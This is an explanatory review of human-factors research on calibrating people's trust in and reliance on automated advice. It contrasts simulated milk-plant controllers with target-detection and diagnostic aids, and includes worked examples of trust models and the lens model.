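# Calibrating reliance on automated advice whose quality is hard to check

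## Trust, reliance and why advice is harder to judge than machinery

Calibrating reliance means matching how much a person depends on a machine to how well the machine performs. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have run laboratory experiments on this problem since at least the 1980s. In some experiments, participants worked with a machine that ran a physical process, such as heating milk. In others, they used software that made a recommendation and left the decision to them. People can usually see a physical process go wrong, but they often cannot tell whether a recommendation was good, even after acting on it.

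An operator can learn much more from one failure of a machine than from one forecast that seems wrong. If an automatic controller fails and pumps hot water into a tank too fast, the tank overheats. The operator has a thermometer and a target temperature, so she soon sees that something is wrong and has a fair idea which machine to blame. But if a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain on Saturday and Saturday is dry, the forecast may still have been good, because even with a perfect forecaster, three in ten of the days with a 70% forecast stay dry. Suppose the user initially thinks it equally likely that rain follows these forecasts 70% of the time or only half the time. A dry Saturday has a probability of 0.3 if the forecaster is good and 0.5 if it is poor, so her probability that it is poor should rise only from 50% to 0.5 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 62.5%.

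### Trust and what people do with it

The usual definitions of trust and reliance come from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that applied ideas about trust between people to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the machine does or recommends. Lee and See connect the two through a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not rely on it, because she has no time to switch it on or because she trusts herself more.

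A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing how much people rely on advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a review of people's use of AI advice in risky decisions, found that when people report less trust, their reliance does not consistently change to match.

Calibration, in Lee and See's sense, is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A doctor might use three diagnostic programs that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time, and expect each to be right about 75% of the time. Her trust is right on average, but its resolution is very poor. She overtrusts the first program and distrusts the third, and her patients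 will be worse off for both errors.

Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each part of a system separately, and may accept a chatbot's spelling corrections but doubt its arithmetic. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust changes as the system's capability changes from moment to moment. A driver may trust her navigation app less on the morning of a street festival, then trust it again the next day.

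Trusting people are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. One explanation they offer is that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

Lee and See describe the failures that follow from bad calibration with two terms from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, usually because a person has unknowingly violated an assumption the automation depends on. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused a faulty navigation system, letting the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting the automation's capabilities. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of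 the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) applied the same terms to automated aids.

With advice, it helps to define the errors by comparison. Over-reliance means following the machine when one's own judgment, or some other source, would have done better, and under-reliance means ignoring it when following it would have done better. Someone who is right 50% of the time and has nothing else to go on should therefore follow a program that is right 60% of the time. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) instead describes overtrust as accepting incorrect recommendations and undertrust as rejecting correct ones. These definitions judge each case separately, so someone who always follows a program that is right 90% of the time overtrusts it in one case out of ten, even though this may still be the best policy open to her. Judging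 case by case also requires knowing the right answer, which an experimenter knows but the user of the advice usually does not.

### How the quality of advice stays out of sight

Lee and See define automation broadly as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. The important distinction here is between process automation, which controls something physical with observable results, and decision aids, which give a person information or advice. A decision aid's output is intangible because it is a claim or a suggestion. A correct diagnosis and a mistaken one can look the same on the screen and be worded with equal confidence.

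To judge such a claim, the user needs the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the actual outcome. It may be unavailable for several reasons.

- The outcome comes late. A pension calculator recommends a monthly contribution, and the saver learns in thirty years whether it was enough.
- The outcome has many causes. A sleep app recommends an earlier bedtime, the user feels better, and she also stopped drinking coffee that week.
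- The outcome is visible only for some decisions. A film service predicts that a viewer will dislike a film, so he skips it and never learns that he would have loved it.
- Nothing ever settles the question. A writing assistant recommends the warmer of two condolence letters. The recipient says thank you, as she would have done for the other one.
- The user could check but does not pay the cost. A chatbot supplies a reference for a claim, and finding out whether the reference exists would take ten minutes in a library catalogue.

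These obstacles affect learning differently. Delay mostly slows it, and a patient person with good records could still learn. Multiple causes add noise, which more cases can average out as long as the other causes are not correlated with the advice. The skipped film is a worse problem because the missing cases are not a random sample. The viewer discovers when the service wrongly recommends a film but never when it wrongly warns him off one, so more experience does not reveal the second kind of error. With the condolence letter, there may be no right answer for experience to reveal. The reference goes unchecked partly by choice, because people consult an aid to save effort and checking everything would cancel the saving.

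Lee and See name three bases of trust: performance, which is what the machine does and has done; process, which is how it works; and purpose, which is why someone built it. A person can infer one from another, for instance by guessing from a long run of good results that the method must be sound. When users can't observe performance, they have to base their trust on process and purpose. Few users of a forecast or a risk score can examine the process either, and evidence of purpose comes largely from reputation and the vendor's marketing.

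According to Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, people who have not yet seen a machine perform commonly assume that it is perfect, and trust it less once they see it err. Their example is people who trusted ChatGPT's output before learning that it could invent citations. If this is the usual pattern, people should over-rely for longer when errors are hidden, because they lower their trust only after seeing a mistake. Under-reliance can also persist, because a person who ignores an aid after one conspicuous error may never notice when it would have helped.

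The difference between judging machinery and judging advice is one of degree. A ship is a physical machine, yet the crew of the *Royal Majesty* went a whole day without noticing that it was off course. Some advice, meanwhile, is easy to check, as when a navigation app directs a driver to a locked car park and the driver sees at once that the directions were wrong.

### Where the contrast comes from

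It is hard to say who first separated process automation from aids with intangible output. Research on trust in advice is about as old as research on trust in controllers. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) list experiments on simulated process control beside a 1989 study by Lerch and Prietula of trust in problem-solving advice, without discussing the difference. They wanted to know whether trust in machines differs from trust in people. When they had 120 students rate words for their connection to trust or distrust, the ratings were similar for machines and people.

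Bisantz and others continued to study decision aids. *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000) reports an experiment on how the cause of an aid's failure affects trust and use. The best-known candidate for the origin of the contrast between advice and machinery is a later experiment by Seong and Bisantz (2008), reported in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust with decision aids*. Participants identified aircraft with the help of an aid whose quality varied, and some also received what the paper calls meta-information. This drew on the lens model, which describes how a judge combines observable cues and how well the result fits the world. Participants who received it performed significantly better, could compensate for a poor aid, and had trust that better matched the aid's quality. This is useful evidence that people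 can calibrate their trust when given a description of the adviser. The paper is less satisfying as the origin of the contrast, because its abstract motivates the work by the danger that people will ignore an aid that malfunctions, which would be an equally good reason to study machinery such as pumps. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012), a chapter on the same framework, comes closer because it singles out situations in which people base their judgments partly on information from an automated aid.

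Other writers have drawn related distinctions. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, observed that researchers had typically treated complacency and automation bias separately. Complacency appears when a person's manual tasks compete for attention with the automated task. Automation bias appears when people using an imperfect decision aid miss something the aid missed or follow its mistaken advice. Lucas and colleagues revise Lee and See's model for systems that serve as decision aids, assistants or coworkers, arguing that it was built for mechanical automation, such as robotic arms on an assembly line. That account slightly oversimplifies the history, since Lee and See list information retrieval among their examples. Lucas and colleagues also base their distinction on human-like intelligence and social behaviour, which is a separate matter from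 whether a user can see the results.

"Tangibility" can be confusing because research on robots often uses it to mean physical presence, or whether the machine has a body in the room or exists only on a screen. A robot receptionist that recommends a restaurant is tangible in that sense, but its recommendation is as intangible as any other restaurant tip. The pump controller may be a few lines of code in a cabinet, but its output is tangible because everyone can read the result on the thermometer.

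Only an experiment that held the machine's reliability, the task and the stakes fixed, and varied only whether people can see how its output turned out, could show that hidden results by themselves make reliance harder to calibrate. It would have to do this for both machinery and advice. No such experiment seems to be on record, though one could easily be missed in a literature spread across ergonomics, psychology and computer science. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak and colleagues, 2017) has the closest design. Pak and colleagues suspected that findings from process control might not apply to consumer technology, and they varied the domain of the technology, its reliability, and whether it supplied information or a decision. But domains differ in many ways at once. Pak and colleagues point out that consumer automation tends not to need constant monitoring, and that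 its failures tend not to lead to injury or the loss of a job. The claim that reliance on advice is harder to calibrate therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and on comparisons between studies that also differ in other respects.

### First answer, advice, final answer

Most later experiments on advice use a design that psychologists developed to study advice between people. The participant, called the "judge", gives a first answer alone, sees advice from a source called the "advisor", and then gives a final answer. For example, a judge might estimate the distance between two cities at 400 kilometres, learn that a program's estimate is 600, and settle on 450. She has moved a quarter of the way towards the program's estimate, and researchers call this fraction the weight of advice.

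The experimenter records a person's first answer, before she sees the advice, to tell whether the advice influenced her. Without it, if she gave the same diagnosis as a program, the experimenter couldn't tell whether she had followed the program or already agreed with it. The experimenter also knows the correct answer and can choose whether to reveal it after each round, so the design is convenient for studying outcome feedback.

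Even when people learn the correct answer, they may not judge the advice on its merits. Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto (2016), in *How users adjust trust in automation*, found that a bad recommendation lowered trust by more than a good one raised it. The changes in trust did not strictly follow the quality of the recommendation, but also depended on people's own ability at the task and the final result. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports a similar pattern among 75 people who, over 40 rounds, gave a first answer, received a recommendation and then gave a final answer. The aid's failures lowered trust more when the final result was bad, and its successes raised trust more when the person's own answer had been wrong. So people who ignored a bad recommendation and got a good result tended to lose less trust in the aid, even though the recommendation was just as bad.

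The judge's first answer also helps her assess the aid when nobody reveals the truth, because she can see how often the aid agrees with her. Suppose she answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time, and that her errors are independent of the aid's. An aid that is right 90% of the time will agree with her on 74% of questions (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and one that is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%. Over 40 questions that is about 30 agreements against about 22, a difference an attentive person might notice. If she is only guessing, which is when she most needs advice, both aids agree with her half the time and she learns nothing about their quality from agreement.

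Outside the laboratory, few people record an answer before they see the automated advice. Spillner and colleagues point out that some studies ask for a decision first, while others show the AI's suggestion at once. This difference may well affect the results, because people tend to give too much weight to an opinion they have committed to. In some tasks, an aid triggers a person's response more or less directly instead of serving as advice. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, separated these two uses with a computational model of an air-traffic task in which participants had to spot aircraft in conflict. Compared with working unaided, people were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. Either use could produce this pattern, but a design that always asks for a considered answer first leaves little room for the aid to trigger the response directly.

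## A simulated milk plant: trust in machinery whose results can be seen

Much of what researchers know about trust in process automation comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant that ran on a laboratory computer. It was a microworld, a simplified version of a real system without the complications that would make an experiment hard to control. Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt one of its several versions, the one Muir and Moray used in their 1996 paper, for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Tsukuba.

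In the rebuilt plant, raw milk enters a main vat and a pump sends it through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised and flows to the output vat. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat for another pass. The participant adjusts the steam by hand, but either types in a pump rate or switches the pump to automatic, which matches its rate to the milk coming in. The screen shows a score, the share of the milk leaving the main vat that ends up pasteurised. If the main vat runs empty, the plant shuts down. Participants can therefore see the consequences of a badly running pump during the same run.

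### Two faults in sixty trials

Lee and Moray's experiment, published in 1992, used a simulated plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which participants could run by hand or leave on automatic. The liquid was orange juice, according to Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. Each participant completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten as training, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that trust rose mildly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault.

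John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments with a simulated plant. Lee reported that both transient and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. After a transient fault, trust fell and then recovered. Lee and See add that with a continuous fault, trust fell until participants understood the fault and learned to work around it. This seems reasonable, because a fault that an operator can correct for does much less harm than one she doesn't understand.

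Lee and Moray's regression model related trust to two features of the current trial: whether a fault occurred, and how much output the plant produced from its input. Because that left out any memory of earlier trials, they also used a time-series model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues write as:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

- T(t) is trust on trial t, T(t−1) is trust on the trial before, and φ₁ is the share of past trust that carries over.
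- P(t) is the plant's performance and A₁ is the weight it receives. φ₂ determines how much the previous trial's performance still counts directly.
- F(t) is the fault and A₂ is its weight, which is negative if faults lower trust. φ₃ determines how much a fault on the previous trial still counts directly.
- a(t) is random noise, which covers everything else that moved the rating.

Suppose that φ₁ is 0.6, performance stays steady, and a single fault lowers trust two points below what it would otherwise have been. If φ₃ is zero, that gap shrinks to 1.2 points on the next trial, then to 0.72, then to 0.43. So trust falls at once and recovers gradually, roughly as it did in the experiment. But under this equation trust eventually recovers fully after the machine is repaired, and Lee and See report that in the 1992 experiment it did not recover fully when reliability improved.

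Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model does not explain why these influences should simply add up, and that it applies only where someone can supply figures for performance and faults. The second limitation matters a good deal for advice. In the plant, both the experimenter and the participant could see how a trial had gone as soon as it ended, whereas the performance figure, P(t), for a pension calculator would not be available for thirty years.

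### Trust minus self-confidence

An operator who distrusts an automatic controller may still be right to leave it on, if she would do worse by hand. In a second paper, from 1994, the same two researchers compared participants' trust in the controllers with their confidence in their own manual control. Participants with high self-confidence and low trust leaned towards manual control, and those with low self-confidence leaned towards the automatic controllers. A later model by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review, defines the preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence. Suppose two operators both rate their trust at 6, but one rates her self-confidence at 4 and the other at 8. The first has a preference of +2 and will tend to use the controller, while the second has a preference of −2 and will tend to switch it off.

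In John Lee's dissertation, a time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in participants' use of the three automatic controllers. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but the biases contribute to it, so the figures don't show how much trust and self-confidence would explain alone. Another of his experiments, with different faults, gave the same result, and the biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation. Reliance also lagged behind changes in what people thought of the machine.

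People who choose in this way have to judge themselves correctly as well as the machine, and they don't always manage it. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. In a study of a navigation aid, errors reduced reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. This was sensible, since drivers who know the streets have a good alternative. But the errors also reduced trust in the aid more among the drivers who knew the city, which is harder to justify, because knowing the streets does not make the aid any worse.

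### Errors that did no harm

Muir and Moray studied smaller faults. Their pump either delivered the rate the participant requested or missed it by a constant or varying error. The display of the pump's rate could also be accurate, off by a constant error, or off by a varying one. Combining the pump and display conditions gave nine plants. In Jieun Lee's version, the constant error was 10%, and the pump's varying error was random with a standard deviation of 2% of the requested rate.

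Any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A careful operator could treat a small error as a warning, since a pump that misses its target slightly today might miss it badly tomorrow. But if trust is about whether the machine will help produce pasteurised milk, the drop looks like an overreaction. Whether participants lowered their trust too far depends on how often harmless errors lead to harmful ones, and the simulated plant had no fixed rate for this.

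The operators had better reason to care about predictability. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant error did. If a pump always delivers 10% too much, an operator who wants 50 litres a second can ask for about 45.5, but she can't compensate this way for an error that changes every time.

Trust otherwise changed very little with experience, though it tended to grow when the pump was accurate or had a constant error, but not when the error varied. Early on, the best predictor of overall trust was faith, the expectation that the pump would cope with situations it had not yet faced. Dependability came next and predictability last, although Muir and Moray had expected predictability to matter first. If that order is right, even people who could watch the pump work at first based their trust on something other than its record.

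### A replication three decades later

Jieun Lee trained twelve male students for at least eight sessions each and analysed the nine who kept the main vat from running empty. The results differed from the original study's in several ways. Errors in the pump's control had no significant effect on overall trust. Averaged over the three displays, trust was 80.3 on a 100-point scale for both the accurate pump and the pump with random errors. Random errors in the display did lower trust, to an average of 74.9 compared with 83.0 for the accurate display.

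The participants' trust had almost no resolution when judged against the pump's accuracy. But the random control error hardly affected the score, which averaged about 95% with either pump, so a participant who cared only about pasteurised milk had no reason to distinguish between them. The constant control error lowered the average score to about 91%. Trust was also about four points lower, but with only nine people this difference in trust could easily be due to chance.

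In interviews, nine of the original twelve said they had noticed errors, but they could not say how the control errors differed from the display errors. This seriously limits what observation can teach. If the display shows 55 litres a second after the operator asked for 50, either the pump or the display may be at fault, and the right response depends on which. The errors may also have been harder to see in the rebuilt plant than in the original. Jieun Lee did not have all the original settings and used a default pump rate of 20 litres a second, while the original rate may have been 80.

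In the replication, dependability, or how much participants felt they could count on the pump, was the best predictor of trust at every stage, so faith did not come first. But the ratings rose and fell together, and a study of nine people can't reliably separate them, so the order in which people's reasons for trust develop remains unsettled.

### Relying on the machine in order to observe it

Of the nine, three ran the pump only by hand and three only on automatic. Lee and See suggest that a loop between trust and reliance produces this kind of all-or-nothing pattern. An operator who trusts a controller uses it, sees it work, and trusts it more, while one who distrusts it switches to manual and stops seeing what it can do, so her trust has little chance to grow. This may be why trust did not fully recover in the 1992 experiment.

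A small difference in initial trust can therefore become a large one. Suppose two operators of the same machine both rate their self-confidence at 6, but rate their trust in the controller at 6.5 and 5.5. The first switches the controller on and watches it succeed twenty times, and her trust might rise to 8. The second works by hand all day, so she learns nothing about the controller and her trust stays at 5.5. The timing of faults matters for a similar reason. Lee and See report that trust holds up better when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and improves.

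The loop can also keep trust too high. Muir and Moray found that people monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and John Lee found that they checked untrusted automation more often. An operator who rarely looks at a controller may miss its occasional faults, so her trust can keep growing.

A pump controller is in one respect harder to assess than advice, because an operator who pumps by hand cannot see what the controller would have done, whereas someone who ignores a forecast can still read it. The forecast's user has difficulty later, in finding out whether the forecast was right. The operator can usually settle her doubts about the controller by switching the pump to automatic for a while and watching the milk, as long as she can accept spoiling some.

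### Reading a boiler from a screen

Physical processes can also become hard to observe. Lee and See quote a boiler operator's account of computerisation, which Zuboff recorded in a field study published in 1988. Before the change, he could tell how the boiler was running from its sound and judge from the fire's colour what adjustments it needed. Other men went by the smell. After the change, he was "uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells".

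His discomfort does not prove that he judged the boiler less well, because a good instrument may be more accurate than an ear or a nose. But he had lost an independent check on the instruments. Near the boiler, he could suspect a gauge that showed a cool furnace while the fire glowed white. At a screen, he saw both the boiler's condition and the instrument's errors only as numbers. Participants in the simulated plants had been in that position from the beginning.

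### How well trust matched the plant

People kept their distrust fairly local. In both Lee and Moray's experiment and Muir and Moray's, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in other, independent controllers. But within a single component, distrust of one function spread to another. This is reasonable when the two functions might fail for the same reason, but it would be a mistake if they were separate.

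But a fall in trust after a fault shows only that trust moved in the right direction. It doesn't show that trust was at the right level before or after, because nobody knows what rating from 1 to 10 is right for a given pump. Reliance is easier to judge, because we can ask whether the participant would have pasteurised more milk by using the automatic pump more often or less often.

The evidence on that question is thin. Muir and Moray's participants had the pump on automatic for 11.67% of the time, against 63.9% in the replication. Jieun Lee suggests that people had become used to automation by 2018, or that the students found manual control hard and lacked confidence in it, although this experiment did not measure self-confidence. The earlier group scored higher than the later one despite using the automatic pump less. The people and the plants differed, so this does not show that working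 by hand was better, but it does mean that the earlier group's low use of the automatic pump can't be put down to bad calibration without further evidence. Overall, seeing the results seems to have let people notice trouble and roughly locate it, but they were slow to trust the machinery again and often unsure exactly what had gone wrong.

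## Target-identification and diagnostic aids: claims the user cannot easily confirm

An operator of the simulated milk plant could judge a pump by what happened to the milk. But someone who asks a program whether a photograph contains a hidden soldier can check the answer only against the photograph, and she may have asked because she couldn't find one herself.

In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues asked students at Cameron University to judge whether slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, each contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. This explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when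 the aid did not deserve the trust.

### Soldiers in the undergrowth

In their 2001 framework, Dzindolet and colleagues give more detail about earlier experiments that used slides of the same terrain. Each student saw about 200 slides for three-quarters of a second each. About half contained a soldier, who was sometimes easy to see and sometimes well hidden. The researchers described the aid to the students as a program that looked for contrasts suggesting a human being. It displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

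Because a student sees each slide only briefly, she can confirm only some of the aid's answers. If the aid reports no soldier and she clearly saw one, she knows it was wrong. If it reports a soldier and she saw nothing, either the aid raised a false alarm or she missed him, and she can't look at the slide again to check. Unless someone tells her the correct answers, the errors she notices will mostly be cases where the aid missed a soldier who was easy to see. She will learn much less about how accurate the aid is on difficult slides, where she most needs help.

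The students initially had very high expectations of the aid. In one experiment, they predicted that it would make only about 14 errors in 200 slides, even though the instructions said it was imperfect. Other students, who expected to see a previous participant's answers, predicted about 46 errors. High expectations may explain why the aid's errors disappointed students, but they don't justify distrusting a reliable aid. A student who expects 14 errors should not lose confidence after the first few. If the aid goes on to make 20, it is still right 90% of the time, slightly less than the 93% she predicted.

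The effect of the explanation is harder to assess. A student who learns that the aid looks for contrasts and that a shadow can fool it could doubt it on slides with deep shadows and believe it on the others. Her trust would then match the aid's accuracy more closely, but she still wouldn't know whether shadows fool it on one slide in ten or four in ten. If the explanation only makes errors seem excusable, it will raise trust in a poor aid as well as in a good one. Since trust rose even when it was unwarranted, at least some students probably treated the explanation as an excuse for the aid's errors.

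### Choosing one's own answers over a better aid's

Some people prefer their own answers even after learning that an aid is more accurate. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Moes and others in which students completed 200 trials and then learned that the aid had made half as many errors as they had. 67% still chose to ignore the aid's decisions.

In the group's own experiments, students answered each slide before they saw the aid's answer. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count on ten randomly chosen slides, with each correct answer earning $0.50 in cafeteria coupons. Of those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% chose their own. People have also rejected forecasting algorithms after seeing them err.

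This choice may have cost the students very little. A student who made 40 errors in 200 slides, against the aid's 20, could expect to get eight of the ten slides right, while the aid would get nine. The difference is 50 cents, which she might willingly give up to earn the coupons herself. When students explained their choices in one experiment, about 17% of those with an automated aid and 44% of those with a human partner mentioned something like a moral obligation to rely on themselves. Nearly a quarter of participants said they trusted the aid less than themselves. So the 81% figure is good evidence that people dislike handing over a whole task, but weaker evidence that they would reject the aid's answer on a particular slide.

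The pattern changed in another experiment, where students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. They knew that their aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. They made errors on 27% of the slides where the aid was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that students misused the aid more than they disused it.

These two percentages cannot establish over-reliance, because even someone who is right to follow an aid will repeat its errors. More worryingly, students received the aids' reliability figures early in the experiment but did not rely more on the more reliable aids. Constant reminders might have helped. In a later experiment, feedback on the aid's superior performance reduced disuse, whether it came after each slide or at the end.

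### Which errors cost an aid the most trust

The tasks that are difficult for people often differ from those that are difficult for programs. A program that detects targets by contrast may miss a soldier standing in the open against a background of the same brightness, but find one whose sleeve shows through a bush. Two target-detection experiments examined what happens when an aid fails on items that people find easy. In one, the aid missed targets on either easy trials or difficult ones. In the other, it erred either on difficult trials only or on both kinds, and its errors were either misses or false alarms.

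Participants whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than participants whose aid failed only on difficult ones. They also needed less evidence to report a target and performed worse overall. The aid's misses and false alarms had similar effects.

The same reasoning would be sensible about a person, since a colleague who can't see a soldier in the open probably can't see one in a bush. Whether it is sensible about a program depends on whether the slides that are hard for people are also hard for the program. This distortion may be strongest when nobody reveals the correct answers, because users then notice the errors on easy slides.

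Whether the user's final answer is right also affects trust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports a 40-round experiment in which participants tried to recognise which of two pictures they had seen before. When a participant initially had the right answer and the aid recommended the wrong one, her trust fell by an average of 5.0 points out of 100 if she switched, but by 3.7 if she kept her answer. In both cases, she could work out that the recommendation was wrong once she learned whether her final answer was right, because there were only two options.

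The final result made no clear difference to trust after good advice. When people started with the wrong answer and the aid recommended the right one, trust rose by 1.9 points if they took the advice and 1.6 if they didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

In this experiment, the effect of the outcome may have opposed the effect of easy errors. People who kept a correct answer despite bad advice had presumably often remembered the picture well, so the aid had made an error on something they found easy. They still lost less trust than people the aid had misled.

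Despite these distortions, people still trusted more accurate aids more. After the last round, average trust was 56.6 for an aid that was right 70% of the time, 73.8 for one that was right 80% of the time, and 81.6 for one that was right 90% of the time. Taking a simple average of the reported changes, trust fell by about 4.3 points after a wrong recommendation and rose by about 1.6 after a right one. At those rates, it takes nearly three right recommendations to offset one wrong one, and trust should hold roughly steady if the aid is right about 73% of the time. Trust will tend to rise if the aid is more accurate than that and fall if it is less accurate, even if people misjudge individual recommendations.

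### Checking a diagnosis

In many diagnostic tasks, users can check the aid's claim if they are willing to take the time. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured how much people check and whether checking protects them. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking or blocked valve, an aid displayed a diagnosis. The students could test it against tank levels, flow readings and history graphs, but they had to click to open each of these, and each stayed visible for only ten seconds.

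Most diagnoses took two to four readings to confirm, and the hardest also required two interventions in the system. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. If she ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed red, so she learned that a diagnosis was wrong only after acting on it.

The first experiment had 56 students, of whom 14 worked without an aid. The other 42 used an aid that either gave only a diagnosis, also listed the necessary actions, or also carried them out once the student agreed. The researchers warned these students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly before getting one wrong.

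On average, the students opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, and this share stayed stable as they gained experience. Over time they cut back only on readings that were useful but not essential, which looks more like efficiency than carelessness. They checked somewhat less when checking took more effort, completing 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. With the most complex faults, students whose aid also carried out the repair tended to skip the interventions.

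Even so, 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, but those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than they had before, which Manzey and colleagues describe as "looking-but-not-seeing".

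The students over-relied on the aid for that fault, since most of them would probably have identified it alone. But the aid helped them overall. They identified nearly all of the 18 earlier faults, and about 98% of all 19 if everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis then found the correct one. The students without an aid averaged about 91% over the same blocks.

Manzey and colleagues cite a similar result for pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. The pilots made better decisions with an aid than without one when its information was accurate, and worse decisions when it was inaccurate, even though they could feel movements that contradicted the aid.

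### What one early failure changed

Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, with 88 students, tested how experience with a diagnostic aid affects checking. Half received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail earlier followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

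A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students significantly more likely to follow the aid's wrong one. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and three did after 20. These numbers are small, but they do not support the idea that people become steadily more careless as an aid keeps succeeding.

The early failure had a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust. Trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for the others, and this difference persisted as their trust recovered. Anyone who looked only at the trust ratings would have concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off.

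Twenty successes to offset one failure is far more than the roughly three needed in the picture-recognition experiment. The rarity of errors may explain some of the difference. If an aid has already been wrong ten times in 40 rounds, users learn little from another mistake, but a first mistake may change their whole idea of what the aid can do.

The researchers also stopped the simulation right after the final diagnosis and asked students what they had seen. Of the eleven who had followed the error, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway. So giving people the means to check advice, and even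 recording that they used it, doesn't guarantee that they compared the advice with the evidence.

### The lens model

A user who can't carefully check every answer might instead learn how the aid generally reaches its answers. The lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work on perception, can describe this. Suppose a judge, either a person or an aid, has to estimate how likely an approaching aircraft is to be hostile. The judge can't observe hostility directly but can observe cues such as the aircraft's speed, altitude and heading. The model compares how these cues relate to whether the aircraft is hostile with how the judge uses them.

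The basic equation is:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is achievement, the correlation between the judge's answers and the truth.
- Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth.
- Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's answers. It is high when the judge uses the cues consistently.
- G is the correlation between these two weighted sums. It is high when the judge gives the cues the right relative weights.
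- C is the correlation between the parts of the truth and of the answers that the weighted sums leave unexplained.

If C is zero, achievement is G × Rₑ × Rₛ, and two aids can be equally accurate for different reasons. Suppose Rₑ is 0.9. A perfectly consistent aid that gives altitude too much weight might have a G of 0.6, so its achievement would be 0.54. An aid with perfect weights but an Rₛ of 0.6 would also reach 0.54. A user who can see the cues and knows that the first aid overweights altitude can correct for it. She can't correct for the second aid's inconsistency, because she doesn't know which way it will err next. If the cues predict the truth so poorly that Rₑ is only 0.54, even an aid with perfect weights and perfect consistency would reach only 0.54, and replacing it with another weighted sum of the same cues wouldn't help.

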